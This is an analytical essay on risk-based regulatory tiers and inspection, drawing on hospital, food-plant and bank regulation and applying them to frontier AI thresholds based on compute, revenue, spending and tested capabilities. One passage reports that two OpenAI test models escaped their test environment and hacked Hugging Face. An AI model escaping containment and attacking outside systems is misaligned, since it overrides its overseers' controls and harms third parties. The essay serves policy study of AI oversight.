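England's Care Quality Commission oversees more than 30,000 health and care providers, too many to inspect often. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, a statistical tool that rated the risk of poor care at each National Health Service trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. The tool was much simpler than an earlier one, which had used hundreds of weighted indicators to produce sixteen risk scores and which critics had found too complex, according to *Wisdom of patients*.

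The Commission used about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, whistleblower reports and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. A trust received 0 on an indicator for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk. The Commission then divided the trust's total points by the maximum possible. If all 150 indicators applied to a trust, the maximum was 300, so 21 points gave it a score of 7 per cent and put it in the highest of six risk bands. All indicators had equal weight, so a poor result on deaths counted the same as an equally poor one on flu vaccination.

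Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, tested whether the scores predicted what inspectors would find. They matched 103 inspections of 90 trusts with each trust's most recent score before the visit. Large specialist teams carried out the inspections, and the Commission rated each trust Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. The researchers first treated the top three risk bands as high-risk and the bottom three as low-risk, as the Commission did.

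| | Outstanding or Good | Requires improvement or Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk trusts** | 11 | 39 |
| **Low-risk trusts** | 10 | 43 |

The tool was right 49 times out of 103 (47.6 per cent). Poor ratings were slightly more common among the low-risk trusts (81 per cent) than among the high-risk ones (78 per cent).

The tool did a little better at finding the very worst trusts. Of the 27 trusts in the highest band, six were rated Inadequate, compared with seven of the other 76, a difference that was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. If the highest band is treated as a prediction of an Inadequate rating, the tool was right for 72.8 per cent of trusts but missed more than half of the Inadequate ones. Predicting that no trust was Inadequate would have been right for 87 per cent.

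The Commission may have used other information to decide which trusts to visit early, which could have made the tool look better or worse in these results than it was. The inspectors' ratings are also an imperfect measure. An informant in *Accounting for failure*, a study of risk-based regulation in the health service, described hospitals "rolling out the red carpet" for visiting inspectors. If the ratings were unreliable, even a good tool would have failed to predict them.

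Griffiths and colleagues could not say why the tool failed. Equal weighting may have masked the useful indicators, or figures for a whole trust may have hidden one bad ward. They suggested using machine learning to look for a better combination of indicators, but also questioned whether targeting was worthwhile when about four-fifths of trusts had poor ratings. In that situation, a regulator would lose little by visiting every trust in turn or choosing trusts at random. The Commission later replaced Intelligent Monitoring with another data tool, CQC Insight. *Wisdom of patients* instead considered combined patient feedback as a way to predict quality.

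### Food plants: sorting by record

American law requires the FDA to identify high-risk food facilities, which it must inspect more often than others. The U.S. Code, in *Targeting of inspection resources*, lists the factors it must consider, including the known risks of the food and the facility's compliance history. The FDA combines them in a series of questions:

1. In the past five years, has the facility had a serious recall, an outbreak of illness, a seriously contaminated sample, or an inspection bad enough to call for official action? If so, it is high-risk.
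2. If not, does it handle a type of food with a history of such problems? If it does not, it is not high-risk.
3. If it does, were its two most recent inspections, within the past six years, both free of significant violations? If so, it is not high-risk. Otherwise it is.

A new plant that packs bean sprouts starts in the high-risk tier because sprouts have a history of outbreaks, and it can leave after two clean inspections. A factory that makes sweets starts outside the tier and enters it only if something goes wrong there. An automated tool has re-sorted plants every two weeks since 2017, so a plant's tier can change soon after its record does. About 22 per cent of the roughly 72,000 facilities are high-risk.

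Under the rule, a plant that handles risky food stays in the higher tier until it has built a good record, which is a sensible way to handle missing information. But the rule also lets a good record offset potential harm, even though sprouts, for example, are no safer as a food after a plant passes two inspections.

The FDA has changed what counts as a bad record. In 2012, a facility had a bad record if one inspection called for official action, or if three or more in five years found lesser problems, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2012). Petfood Industry's *FDA releases high-risk food facility criteria under FSMA* reported that the first sorting put 22,325 of 82,000 facilities, or 27 per cent, in the high-risk tier.

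The law also requires the FDA to consider how well each facility analyses and controls its own hazards, which might reveal a problem before anyone falls ill. The agency could not use this factor in 2012 and is still examining how to do so. It therefore sorts facilities mainly by harm and violations already discovered.

Regulators cannot easily test whether the labels are accurate. Inspectors visit high-risk plants more often, so they will find more violations there even if the plants are no worse than others. Those violations keep the plants in the high-risk tier. A fair test would require inspecting both tiers equally often, as the Commission roughly did in its programme to inspect every hospital trust.

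### How sorting fails

**Similarity to an earlier product can become a poor proxy for risk.** Under 510(k), a new device may differ slightly from its predicate, which differed slightly from its own predicate. Each step can be reasonable even though the latest device bears little resemblance to the first in the chain. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* calls this predicate creep and names it as one cause of well-known failures of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found 771 links among 477 different meshes. A regulator can look for this kind of drift by comparing new products with their distant ancestors or by watching for serious harm from products in a supposedly lower-risk tier.

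Fixed dollar thresholds drift in the other direction, because banks cross them as prices rise and the economy grows, without becoming more important. The Fed's second score has the same flaw because its coefficients are fixed. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, published by a group that represents the largest American banks, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue that economic growth has pushed up the surcharges without any rise in the banks' systemic importance. The group's members would gain from lower surcharges, but the Fed accepts the basic point and has proposed to adjust the coefficients every year for growth and inflation. Regulators can spot this drift when a tier fills up while its members' market shares stay the same. Measuring shares, as the first score does, avoids the problem, but it would not detect all the banks doubling their risky business together, because their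 shares would not change.

The Fed is also preparing to change the thresholds between its categories. In October, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that banks would have to be bigger before tougher standards applied. A Reuters report, relayed by the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 in *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), said that the top threshold would likely rise from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion, and that some requirements would start at about $150 billion instead of $100 billion. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that some thresholds had not changed in four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The Fed is working on a proposal to update its own thresholds every five years.

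Firms bunch at regulatory thresholds, leaving a crowd just below the line and a gap above it. Other Dodd-Frank rules begin at $10 billion in assets. Before the Act, about 15 per cent of banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion went on to cross that line and stay above it for a year. Afterwards, about 7 per cent did (Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, 2016).

The Cleveland Fed found that banks bunch just below regulatory size thresholds, and that the bunching shifts when the thresholds change. Between 2016 and 2023, bunching below $50 billion faded once that threshold was gone, and the share of banks growing past it roughly doubled. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. This is good evidence that the thresholds caused the bunching. Still, five banks crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before, so the new rules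 slowed some banks without stopping growth.

Researchers can also use bunching to estimate what the rules cost, since a bank will give up only so much growth to avoid them. Alvero, Ando and Xiao, in *Watch What They Do*, calculate that crossing $10 billion in assets costs a bank the same as a 0.41 per cent tax on its profits, and that crossing $50 billion adds 0.11 per cent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, this comes to about $4 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers.

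Some bunching is likely wherever stricter rules cost money. It becomes a problem if the firms just below the line are as dangerous as those just above it, or if they only appear to be below it. Banks' surcharges currently depend on several figures from a single day, 31 December, so a bank can lower those figures briefly at the end of the year. A dip in December that reverses in January would reveal this, and the Fed proposes to use annual averages instead. Bunching is hard to detect when there are very few firms. The Cleveland Fed could not test for it at the $700 billion line because only six banks were near that size, and there are about as few frontier AI developers.

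A regulator that seldom inspects its low-risk firms will find few problems there, and may mistake that for proof that it sorted them correctly. It can check by inspecting some low-risk firms at random. The Care Quality Commission found poor care at 43 supposedly low-risk trusts because it had promised to inspect every trust, whatever its risk score.

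## Sorting AI developers and models into tiers

Laws on frontier AI sort models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and some also sort companies by revenue. Both figures, like a bank's size, are easier to measure than the danger a model or company poses. Other schemes sort companies by their spending on AI research, or models by what they can do in tests.

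### Training compute and revenue

A rough formula for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that a model uses to process each token (piece of text), and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. V3, released the same year by the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

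Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong in a stricter tier, for models with "systemic risk", once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model does not belong in that tier. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold because of other features, such as its test results or number of users.

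California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains a model above that threshold is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, and only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns. California's technology department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

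New York's RAISE Act was amended to be close to California's SB 53 and uses the same two thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 also places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. Both take effect in January 2027, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes both as inspired by SB 53.

The table applies the European and Californian tests to the two real models above and to two invented ones.

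| Model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek's V3** (3.3 × 10²⁴) | Below the line, though the Commission could add it | Not a frontier model |
| **Meta's Llama 3.1** (3.8 × 10²⁵) | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| **2 × 10²⁶, from a company with no revenue** | Presumed to carry systemic risk | A frontier model, but its developer escapes the duties of large ones |
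| **2 × 10²⁶, from a company with revenue of $2 billion** | Presumed to carry systemic risk | A frontier model from a large frontier developer |

The revenue test exempts start-ups and university laboratories, but also any company that has raised billions of dollars and trained a very capable model without yet selling it. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can stay out of the upper tier for months after it has become large.

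### How the laws count later training

Developers used to spend nearly all their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They now spend much more on later stages, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Both the EU and California count the compute used in these later stages. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by other models), but the definition in California's SB 53 does not mention it.

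Whether a model is covered could depend on whether officials read the definition to include the computation used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁵ on generating synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ with the synthetic data, which is above California's threshold, and 9.5 × 10²⁵ without it, which is below the threshold.

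Suppose a second company downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds 10²⁶, but SB 53 applies only to a company that has itself used that much, so this model makes neither company a frontier developer. In Europe, the original developer is already in the stricter tier. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company becomes responsible as well only if it adds more than a third of the original compute, and here it adds 22 per cent.

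### Capable models below the line

Supporters of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, chose 10²⁶ operations to capture the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3. The number has turned out to be too high for that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure already includes later training, according to an Anthropic employee's clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, so counting that training does not bring these models over the state laws' threshold.

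Anthropic did not publish figures for each model. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fell below the line of 10²⁶ operations and that the more capable Mythos and Fable models were above it. If so, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, because one model above the line is enough and the company's revenue is far more than $500 million. But SB 53 would not require it to publish a transparency report when it released a model below the line. The law would not cover a rival that kept every model below 10²⁶, however capable those models were. The EU's line would cover any of these models that used more than 10²⁵ operations.

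A fixed compute threshold can become too lax and too strict at the same time. As training methods improve, more models of a given capability will fall below it. Nesov supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. Under those assumptions, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations. Cheaper computing has the opposite effect, because it allows more companies to train models above the threshold, including models that are no longer near the frontier.

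*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

Even a covered company can have an accident that falls outside the law. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the hack met SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. It had opposed the law before it passed, but in August it asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

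### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, pointed out the problem with compute thresholds before Kaplan's disclosure. Their *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) uses the example of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and the model did better the longer it had to think. Training compute does not include the computing that a model uses to think about a question. The smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

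Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators can count training compute consistently. They ask whether a developer should count a failed experiment, or a training run that crashed and had to restart from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing that its users pay for might count as training. If a covered model produces a better method for building AI systems, perhaps a small successor built with that method should be covered too. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would prefer whichever answers kept their models below the threshold.

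Their alternative is entity-based regulation, in which a law covers a company because of its characteristics as a company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company's annual spending changes more slowly than its training methods, and legislators without technical expertise can understand it more easily.

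Covering the company would also bring in dangers that do not belong to any single model:

- A foreign government could steal a training secret that the developer guarded badly.
- An employee could sabotage the systems that monitor the company's AI.
- A capable model that knows little about biological weapons could work with a weaker one that knows more.

It would also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model, since developers constantly modify and combine old ones. The company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found.

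Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast AI with medicines. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it. An AI model that millions of people use is more like a bank's products, which can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal controls fail.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be obvious. SB 53 already combines the revenues of affiliates.

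They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They accept that entity-based rules might then be inadequate, though still necessary for the leading companies, and admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Kaplan's disclosure strengthens both their case against compute thresholds and this objection. If developers need less computing to reach a given ability, they will probably need less money too, and a fixed spending threshold will miss more of them.

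Some proposals combine several tests. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, listed several tests of scale: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, annual AI research spending or AI revenue above $500 million, training compute above 10²⁶ operations, and more than 500 AI staff. The fundraising test could cover a well-funded laboratory with no products. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a company would also have to develop or control systems above a capability threshold set by a new state commission to be covered. A small company with a very dangerous model would not be covered if it met none of the tests of scale.

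The governor's office went further in November 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. A minimum standard for every company would reduce the harm from sorting mistakes, because companies in the lower tier would still have some duties. But it would also cover far more firms, most of them harmless, and use up officials' time.

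### Testing what a model can do

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, in November 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Each developer would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could better understand and monitor its models.

This measure improves on compute because it reflects more efficient training, which lowers the loss even if the developer uses no more operations. But it does not reflect anything a model learns afterwards. In figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces from Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o3's 149. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses also had different scores, of 130, 133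 and 140.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Developers could change a model's measured loss by altering how they train or evaluate it. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

Safety frameworks instead name specific abilities that would be dangerous. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer might test for one by asking novices to simulate the main steps in making a biological weapon, some with access to the model and some without. The developer then measures how much the model raised the novices' success rate.

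The table simplifies the main thresholds at three companies. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face hack.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical and biological weapons** | Lower: significant help for people with basic training to make known types of weapon. Higher: significant help with novel weapons | High: meaningful help for novices to make known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
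| **Cyberattacks** | No formal threshold in its February 2026 policy | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| **AI research** | A dramatic acceleration of AI progress, observed or expected | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Progress substantially faster than historical rates, or full automation of any Google AI research team at similar cost |
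| **Loss of control** | Enough access and autonomy to create opportunities for serious sabotage | Areas of research without fixed thresholds | Reasoning that might let a model undermine human control |

Thresholds like these can catch a small, cheap model that compute and spending tests would miss. But they depend on words such as "significant" and "substantially", and the companies would not always agree on whether a model had crossed one. If AI doubled the pace of progress, Google DeepMind might well consider that substantially faster, but it would fall far short of the fivefold acceleration OpenAI sets for its top level. A regulator that relied on each company's thresholds could treat two equally capable models differently.

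Another problem with writing capability thresholds into law, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, is that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under regulation. They also point out that such abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A regulator could reduce the incentive not to look by requiring every large developer to run the same tests, so that avoiding them would itself be a breach.

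### The federal test for hacking ability

The US government has chosen a capability test for cyber risk. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

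The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

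The review therefore comes before limited release to partners, who may get the model well before the public does. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also tells officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The "covered frontier model" label can therefore bring a developer customers as well as scrutiny.

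The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), nevertheless thought the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight, and advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. ARI's August account of the government regularly blocking releases suggests developers may have less choice than the order implies.

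The resulting framework remains unpublished, and it reportedly exempts open models, which anyone can download. That would be a serious gap, because a review before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it if someone discovers a new danger, but nobody can recall copies of an open model.

Secrecy has some advantages. Banks bunch just below thresholds they can see, and an AI developer would find it harder to train a model to score just below a secret one. Publishing detailed tests of hacking ability might also help attackers. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests work or whether the NSA applies them equally to every company. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might receive the label without learning how close its model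 was to avoiding it. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not receive the label.

### Who declares a threshold reached

Under SB 53, developers add up their own training compute, and under safety frameworks they usually interpret their own test results. The European Commission can overrule a developer that thinks its model belongs in the lower tier. The NSA's director determines what counts as a covered frontier model, but depends on developers to volunteer their models for the framework.

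Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows the difficulty of leaving the decision to the company. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. On 5 November METR published its own assessment, based on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with research.

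Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing does not show that METR's assessment caused the announcement.

Including expected progress in a threshold gives a company time to prepare before a danger arrives, which is valuable when progress is fast, but it also makes the threshold harder to enforce. A regulator can repeat a test on an existing model, but cannot easily prove that managers should have expected more from the next one. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers accelerate. As a result, outsiders could not fully check METR's conclusion either.

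In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Their work would help a regulator only if they could report results that were inconvenient for the company.

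Good access does not make the tests reliable. One widely used measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025. They also found that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

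The leading models' time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months. California reviews its definitions annually, so a threshold could stay in place for a year, during which time horizons would grow about tenfold at that rate.

AI capability also has no natural unit. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure works like a thermometer, where each additional degree means the same amount of extra heat. Ten more points on one benchmark may represent a much larger improvement than ten on another. This matters most for thresholds defined by acceleration, because the same models could appear to improve steadily on one scale and dramatically on another.

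Tests are more informative when a model succeeds than when it fails. If a model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a well-defended system, it clearly has that ability. If it fails, the cause may be that testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A single success can therefore justify moving a model into a higher tier, but one failed test is a weak reason to move it down.

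## How often and how deeply to inspect

Once a regulator has sorted firms into tiers, it has to decide how often to inspect each tier and how much to examine on each visit. Few regulators have the resources to watch every firm closely, so economists have studied how to get the most compliance from a limited number of inspections.

### Harrington's two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why compliance with American pollution rules was quite high even though inspectors seldom visited and fines were small and rare. If firms had simply compared the cost of complying with the penalty they expected, many more would have broken the rules.

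In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a lightly inspected group and a heavily inspected one, and moves them between the groups according to their record. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory, using these rules in one version:

| | Light group | Heavy group |
|---|---|---|
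| **Chance of inspection each round** | 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
| **Fine if caught** | 50 | 300 |
| **Expected fine** | 10 | 150 |
| **After an inspection that finds a breach** | Moves to the heavy group | Stays |
| **After an inspection that finds compliance** | Stays | 90 per cent chance of returning to the light group |

Suppose complying costs a firm 200 a round. The expected fine is below 200 in both groups, so a firm that looked only one round ahead would never comply.

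A firm that looks further ahead does best by cheating in the light group and complying in the heavy one. Let V₁ be its total expected cost from now on if it starts in the light group, and V₂ its cost if it starts in the heavy group. If the firm values each round at 0.9 times the one before,

V₁ = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8V₁ + 0.2V₂)

V₂ = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45V₁ + 0.55V₂)

The 0.45 is the 50 per cent chance of an inspection multiplied by the 90 per cent chance of release. Solving the equations gives V₁ ≈ 599 and V₂ ≈ 877, so being in the light group is worth about 277 to the firm. For a firm in the heavy group, complying costs 50 more this round than the expected fine, but it brings a 45 per cent chance of gaining 277 next round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112, today. The firm therefore complies even though the fine alone would not make it do so, an effect economists call leverage.

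The regulator therefore gets more compliance from the same budget. A firm following this strategy spends about 69 per cent of its time in the light group and 31 per cent in the heavy one. Among 100 such firms, about 31 comply at any moment, and inspectors make about 29 visits a round. If inspectors spread those 29 visits evenly and fined every violator they caught 300, the expected fine would be about 88, and no firm would comply.

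The model implies, awkwardly, that the firms in the light group are the ones breaking the rules. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that dividing firms this way has no advantage if the regulator wants all of them to comply all the time. The threat of a move to the heavy group has no effect on a firm that never breaks the rules, so the expected fine in the light group has to exceed the cost of complying. With a maximum fine of 300 and a compliance cost of 200, inspectors would have to visit two-thirds of the firms in the light group every round.

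Harrington's scheme suits the parts of oversight where an occasional lapse is tolerable. A regulator may accept partial compliance with a rule on paperwork or minor emissions, but it would not want an AI developer to guard a dangerous model properly only when closely watched. A developer with a good record might therefore earn fewer audits of its routine reports, while officials kept checking its most dangerous work just as often.

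Friesen also proposes a version that needs fewer inspections than Harrington's. The regulator moves firms into the heavy group at random, never inspects the light group, and releases a firm only after an inspection shows that it is complying. This scheme becomes impossible if the regulator wants a high rate of compliance or if complying is very expensive.

### Do people behave as the model predicts?

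Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students act as firms for small amounts of money, each choosing 61 times whether to comply or violate. In the version described above, the model predicts that everyone will violate in the light group and comply in the heavy one. The students violated 89 per cent of the time in the light group and 37 per cent in the heavy one.

As Harrington expected, violations in the heavy group rose, from 37 to 49 per cent, when the chance of release fell from 90 to 10 per cent. But the model predicts a jump from none to all, because it assumes that people always choose the cheaper option, however small the difference. The students made more mistakes when mistakes cost them less. A regulator that relied on the model should therefore make the reward for good behaviour clearly larger than the minimum the model requires.

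There is less evidence from real firms, because nobody knows what uninspected firms are doing. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills in which inspectors visited violators more often for one or two quarters after catching them. Another study, of Canadian petroleum storage sites, found that inspections slightly deterred later violations. Both findings are consistent with the model, but neither shows that it explains why most firms comply.

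Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, explain the same puzzle differently. An agency may tolerate some breaches in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, so enforcement that looks weak may be part of a bargain. Harrington's explanation implies that a regulator should watch a firm more closely after every breach it finds, while Heyes and Rickman's implies that it may gain by overlooking some.

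### What inspections achieve

Some of the clearest evidence that inspections reduce harm comes from workplaces. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar, eligible firms that the agency did not choose. The inspected firms later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or made firms more likely to close. Because the agency chose at random, the inspections are the most likely cause of the improvement.

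Random inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the state's pollution regulator, which doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits they chose themselves.

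Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. When it chose for itself, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit the plants it expected to pollute most ten times. They estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would. The regulator did this despite having poor information about pollution, and they estimate that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

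Targeting did better in Gujarat than in English hospitals, where the Care Quality Commission's risk scores hardly predicted what inspectors would find. The Gujarat inspectors used their own judgement, while the Commission's scores weighted every indicator equally. That might explain the different results, but so might the many other differences between factories and hospitals. Regulators also need some random visits to check whether their targeting works, a benefit the Gujarat experiment did not measure.

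There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect all of them rather than a random sample. It could still choose at random which model, safeguard or test result to examine, so that developers could not prepare only the parts they expected officials to check.

Inspections are also less effective when they have no consequences. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution in the United States and found that an additional inspection had a small effect compared with an additional fine. An additional fine cut violations statewide by about two-thirds in the following year, because other firms noticed it. The study compares small changes in inspections and fines, so it does not show that a regulator could stop inspecting, and without inspections a regulator would often have no breach to fine.

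### Closer supervision of banks

A regulator that already watches the most dangerous firms closely also needs to know whether more attention would help. Comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks would be misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are large, complex or in trouble.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found a way around this. Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts supervises the bank holding companies based there, and its staff concentrate on the largest. A bank among the five largest in one district might rank much lower in another. According to Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Banks?* (2016), Fed records show that the top five in a district receive 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

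Hirtle and colleagues matched top banks, which received more supervisory attention, with similar banks in other districts. The top banks had steadier earnings, and their proportion of loans in serious arrears was about 15 to 25 per cent lower. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings, which made a bank as much safer as raising its capital by 1.5 to 2 percentage points would. The difference in risk was larger in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

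The matching may have missed a relevant difference between the banks. Being one of the biggest banks in a region could bring loyal customers or weaker competition, and either might make a bank safer regardless of supervision. Hirtle and colleagues tried to allow for this but could not rule it out. They also could not tell which of the supervisors' activities accounted for the difference in safety. All three worked at the New York Fed, which is itself a bank supervisor.

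A drop in bank examinations in the 1980s suggests that less inspection leads to more risk-taking. In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings banks in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff refused to go. Examinations became less frequent while the office rebuilt its staff. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that savings banks in the district took much more risk and grew faster than those elsewhere. The move had nothing to do with how risky these banks were, which makes it a useful natural experiment. The main difficulty is that Texas was also going through an oil and property boom, so the result depends on how well the study separated the effects of the boom from those of fewer examinations.

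The bank studies are probably more relevant to frontier AI than the workplace one, because they concern large, complicated firms that a supervisor already knows well. But they measure bad loans and unstable earnings, which are common enough to compare statistically. Nobody could use the same method to test whether closer supervision prevents an AI catastrophe, because there would be too few catastrophes to compare.

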